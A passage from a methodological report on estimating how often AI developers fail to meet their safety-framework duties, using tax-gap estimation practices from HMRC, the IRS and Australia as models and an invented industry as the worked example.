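The 25% figure is hard to believe because it would be right only if developers complied perfectly in every decision they failed to declare. If the undeclared decisions had the same 30% violation rate as the declared ones, the gap would also be 30%. The gap would be lower if developers mostly left out trivial updates, and higher if they left out awkward cases.

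Auditors can narrow the range by examining the ten of the 20 undeclared decisions that appear on the outside list. If they found four violations and missed none, the gap would lie between 28% and 37%, a range half as wide as before.

### Why the public cases gave a lower number

Assuming that one in five violations becomes public, the four public cases gave an estimate of only 20 violations, compared with 30 from the audits. Chance could explain the difference, since the range for the public-case estimate was 7 to 47. Otherwise, at least one assumption is wrong. If there are 30 violations, only about 13% have become public, not the assumed 20%. If there are 20, the auditors caught 90% of them, not the assumed 60%.

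The example with 30 planted violations put the detection rate between about 41% and 77%, so the one-in-five assumption is more likely to be wrong. The analyst should publish both totals with this explanation rather than average them, because averaging would give a guess about exposure the same weight as a measurement.

The UK tax authority, HMRC, faces a similar conflict. It estimated that wealthy people underpaid by £1.9 billion in 2022–23. But according to the National Audit Office's *Collecting the right tax from wealthy individuals* (2025), the extra tax that HMRC says it secures from them each year rose by £3 billion between 2019–20 and 2023–24. Either wealthy people had been underpaying by much more than HMRC thought, or they had become much less compliant and HMRC had recovered almost exactly the increase. *The gap in the Tax Gap* (2025), an article by the British tax policy group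 TaxWatch, calls such a large change in behaviour highly unlikely.

HMRC replies that the two figures aren't comparable, which is partly fair. The tax gap is what remains unpaid after enforcement. Also, investigations that yielded over £100,000 took 40 months on average, so the revenue from investigations in one year can come from much earlier returns. The National Audit Office still concluded that the estimate was too uncertain to rule out far more non-compliance than HMRC had detected. An AI regulator could make its own comparison easier by recording when each violation occurred and whether the public already knew about it.

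### Which assumption matters most

The calculation behind the combined range is:

compliance gap = (*F*/*d* + *U* × *w*) / (100 + *U*)

*F* is the number of violations projected from the audits (18), *d* is the detection rate (0.6), and *U* is the number of undeclared decisions (20). The share of undeclared decisions that were violations, *w*, could be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows the results of changing one figure at a time and then several together. The calculation for disputed cases assumes that two of the seven violations in the audit sample were disputed.

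| What changes | Values tried | Gap if all undeclared decisions met their duties | Gap if none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 25% | 42% |
| Number of undeclared decisions | 10 to 30 | 23% to 27% | 36% to 46% |
| Disputed violations | Neither or both counted | 18% to 25% | 34% to 42% |
| Violations projected from the sample | 8 to 28 | 11% to 39% | 28% to 56% |
| Detection rate, from the second team's five findings | 15% to 95% | 16% to 83% | 32% to 100% |
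| Detection rate, from 30 planted violations | 41% to 77% | 19% to 37% | 36% to 53% |
| Undeclared and disputed cases, and detection rate from the second team | As above | 10% to 91% | 21% to 100% |
| Undeclared and disputed cases, and detection rate from planted violations | As above | 13% to 40% | 24% to 57% |

At a detection rate of 15%, the formula gives more violations than decisions, so the table counts all 100 listed decisions as violations.

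Uncertainty about the detection rate matters most if the only evidence for the rate is the second team's five findings. With 30 planted violations, it matters less than sampling error. A regulator should therefore test its auditors before it pays for a larger sample. The number of undeclared decisions has a fairly small effect on the estimate, but what developers did in those decisions changes it by 17 percentage points.

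The last two rows combine extreme values that are unlikely to occur together, and they leave out sampling error. When errors are independent, statisticians usually combine them by adding the squares of the relative errors:

√((4.9/18)² + (0.089/0.6)²) = 0.31

Here 4.9 is the standard error of the 18 projected violations, and 0.089 is the standard error of a detection rate measured with 30 planted violations. The standard error of the corrected total is therefore 31% of 30, or about 9.3 violations, which gives an approximate 95% range of 12 to 48. Dividing by 120 gives a gap of between 10%, if all the undeclared decisions met their duties, and 57%, if none did. Uncertainty about the 120 raises the upper figure by only about one percentage point.

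This range is wide, but it excludes the naive estimate of 4%. The two audit teams together identified nine violations, which is already 7.5% of the 120 decisions. Without the two disputed violations, the figure would still be about 6%.

The range also leaves out decisions that outsiders had no chance of finding. If there were 40 such decisions, the gap could be from 19% to 56%, before counting sampling or detection error.

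### When a Bayesian model helps

In a Bayesian model, the analyst states a starting belief, called a prior, about each unknown and updates it with the data. This is useful when data are scarce but there is some relevant experience from elsewhere. The model can also exclude impossible answers, such as 120 violations in 100 decisions, and combine all the errors in one calculation.

With little data, however, the prior can largely determine the result. Suppose an optimist's prior is equivalent to having seen auditors catch six of ten earlier violations, and a sceptic's to having seen them catch two of ten. Both then learn that the first team caught three of the second team's five violations. The optimist now estimates a detection rate of 9/15, or 60%, and the sceptic 5/15, or 33%. If they had instead seen the results for 30 planted violations, they would disagree much less:

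| Starting belief | Violations after the second team's check | Violations after 30 planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors catch six in ten | 30 | 30 |
| Auditors catch two in ten | 54 | 36 |

Nobody has examined the ten decisions that appear on neither list, so a Bayesian model's output for them would only reflect the analyst's assumptions. Reporting bounds for those decisions is more honest.

HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) describes one way to obtain starting assumptions. HMRC had tried detection-controlled estimation but had too few cases per examiner. For some estimates it used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. It asked experienced auditors how much tax goes undetected in audits, told them the group's average, and asked again. HMRC used the third-round average as the multiplier, not as an input to a Bayesian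 model.

This approach is cheap and can be repeated when audit methods change, but HMRC accepts that the result depends on who is on the panel. Showing panel members the average may also bring their answers closer together without giving them new evidence. An AI regulator should therefore publish the spread of first-round answers as well as the final average.

HMRC also published lower, central and upper multipliers for its random audits. For business income they were 1.000, 1.908 and 3.075, which correspond to detection rates of 100%, 52% and 33%. The range is helpful, but HMRC took the figures from American research that used data from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and acknowledged that they didn't fit British taxpayers exactly.

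A regulator should publish its priors before the audits begin, with the evidence for them and any financial ties the experts have to developers. Afterwards, it should show the result under a more optimistic and a more sceptical prior. Otherwise, it could choose the prior that gives the answer it wants.

### How tax authorities report their uncertainty

The IRS gives no margin of error for the US tax gap because it estimates the components in such different ways. Its 2022 projection also uses some old compliance rates, such as those for large corporations, which come from audits covering 2005–2011.

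The projection could even move in the wrong direction. For individual income tax, the IRS assumes that the unpaid tax on each type of income grows as fast as the amounts people report. If people started hiding more income, they would report less, and the projected gap would shrink. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it applied last year's violation rate to this year's list, because developers could lower the estimate by declaring fewer decisions.

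Technical choices also affect the estimate. The IRS calculates that measuring growth differently would have lowered its 2022 projection of $696 billion by $39 billion, or about 6%. That comparison is in the methodology report, but the headline gives only the $696 billion figure.

HMRC is more open about uncertainty. Its *Tax gaps* (2026) rates the uncertainty of each component of the tax gap from "very low" to "very high", based on how much of the problem the model covers, the method and the data. No component is rated below "medium". Components rated "medium" make up 51% of the tax gap, "high" 35% and "very high" 14%. The "high" share rose from 8% a year earlier because HMRC became less confident in its estimate for small companies' corporation tax.

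These ratings show readers which components to distrust, but not how wrong they might be. A "very high" rating can mean that "almost all the tax base and population are missing" from the model, according to HMRC's definition as quoted by TaxWatch. In the 2025 edition, 15 of the 24 rated components were "high" or "very high", yet the headline figure had no error bars. HMRC responds that these components made up only 21% of the gap by value. TaxWatch answers that their share would be larger if HMRC has underestimated them, which is a good reason not to judge an uncertain component's importance by its estimated size.

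A favourable reliability rating can also hide a weak assumption. The Australian Taxation Office's *High wealth income tax gap* (2022) rates the reliability of its estimate as high but notes that the estimate is still sensitive to assumptions about what auditors miss.

HMRC advises readers to focus on trends rather than absolute numbers. That works if the errors stay about the same each year, but they may not. The House of Commons committee report *Tackling the tax gap* found that HMRC's July 2020 revisions had reversed trends it had previously reported. Tax Adviser's *Tax gap up* (2026) quoted a professional body as saying that HMRC had made large upward revisions for a third year in a row.

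Revisions can change whether compliance appears to have improved, as an example from TaxWatch shows. In 2025, HMRC put the tax gap for 2023–24 at 5.3% of the tax due. That was lower than its revised estimate of 5.6% for the year before, but higher than the 4.8% it had originally published for that year. Readers need to see both the original and the revised figure to judge whether compliance improved or only the estimates changed.

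An AI regulator should give its range in the same sentence as its main estimate and rate the uncertainty of each component, as HMRC does. It also shouldn't treat a lower estimate of noncompliance as a measure of its own success. Hemel and colleagues warn that the IRS could shrink the measured tax gap by telling examiners not to challenge aggressive claims. An AI regulator could similarly lower its estimate by recording doubtful decisions as compliant.

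### Weighting violations by severity

Because scope decisions have no common unit, a plain count treats a late report the same as a missing safeguard on a dangerous model. An analyst could add weights, but the choice of weights can determine which developer looks worse. Suppose one developer publishes ten reports late and another omits one safeguard from a dangerous model. The first looks worse if a missing safeguard counts as fewer than ten late reports, and the second looks worse if it counts as more. The regulator could publish that threshold and let readers judge. Most people would probably put the weight far above ten if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

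Large weights also make estimates from small samples unstable. Suppose exactly one of the 80 decisions in the second group is a severe violation, and the analyst counts it as 100 late reports. A random sample of 30 would miss it 62.5% of the time, giving an estimate of zero for severe violations. If the sample included it, the estimate would be 267 (100 × 80/30). The estimates would average 100 over many samples, but no single estimate would be close to that. The IRS describes a similar risk for people with very high incomes, because a small sample of their returns may miss the few with the largest errors.

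A simpler solution is to publish separate counts for failures of different severity:

| Class | What belongs in it | Projected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguard | A model was above a threshold without the promised protection, including models the developer had wrongly cleared | 7 |
| Missing assessment | The developer skipped a required assessment, so nobody knows whether the model was above a threshold | 8 |
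| Late or missing document | The developer did the work but didn't report it on time | 3 |

The numbers divide the 18 projected violations in the invented industry into classes, on the assumption that the six violations found in the group of 80 were two wrongly cleared models, three skipped assessments and one late report. If auditors later test an unassessed model and find that it was above a threshold, they should move the case to the first class. People who disagree about weights could still agree on these counts.

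Within each class, the auditor can record how long the failure lasted and how many people could use the model, which are easier to establish than the harm that might have resulted. Good conduct elsewhere shouldn't reduce the count of failures. GAO explains that the IRS subtracts overstated tax from understated tax, but an extra safeguard on one model doesn't protect the public from another model that lacks one.

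### A reporting template

A published estimate should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. The template below uses the invented industry as its example.

| Item | Entry for the invented industry | What outsiders can do now | What needs audit powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 100 declared decisions, 10 found by the auditor and about 10 on neither list | List public models and announced updates | Obtain developers' own lists, internal uses and computing records |
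| Coding rule | Own-rule and fixed standards, with disputed cases counted both ways | Write and publish the whole rule | Nothing |
| Sampling probabilities | 10 of 20 decisions declared above a threshold, and 30 of the other 80 | Draw a random sample of public releases | Draw from all listed decisions |
| Raw findings | 1 violation in the first group and 6 in the second, of which 2 were disputed | Check duties to publish | Check assessments, safeguards and internal use |
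| Corrections | 18 raised to 30, using a detection rate of 60% | Have a second team repeat the document checks | Repeat full audits and plant violations in them |
| Range | 25% to 42%, or 10% to 57% with sampling and detection errors | Publish bounds, which will usually be very wide | Narrow the bounds with audit results |
| Revision log | Changes to frameworks, the reference rule and earlier estimates | Track published frameworks and their own estimates | Recode audited decisions under the old and new rules |

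The regulator should publish the raw findings even if it is confident in its corrections, because later researchers may find a better way to estimate what auditors miss. It should also report the share of the final estimate that comes from corrections. In the invented industry, 12 of the 30 estimated violations among listed decisions, or 40%, come from the correction for missed violations.

A watchdog group could complete a small version of this template today. It could list every model that the twelve developers with published frameworks released in a year, choose 40 at random, and check whether each required document appeared on time. This would estimate the violation rate for duties to publish, with a margin of error, but it would leave out wrongly cleared models and internal uses.
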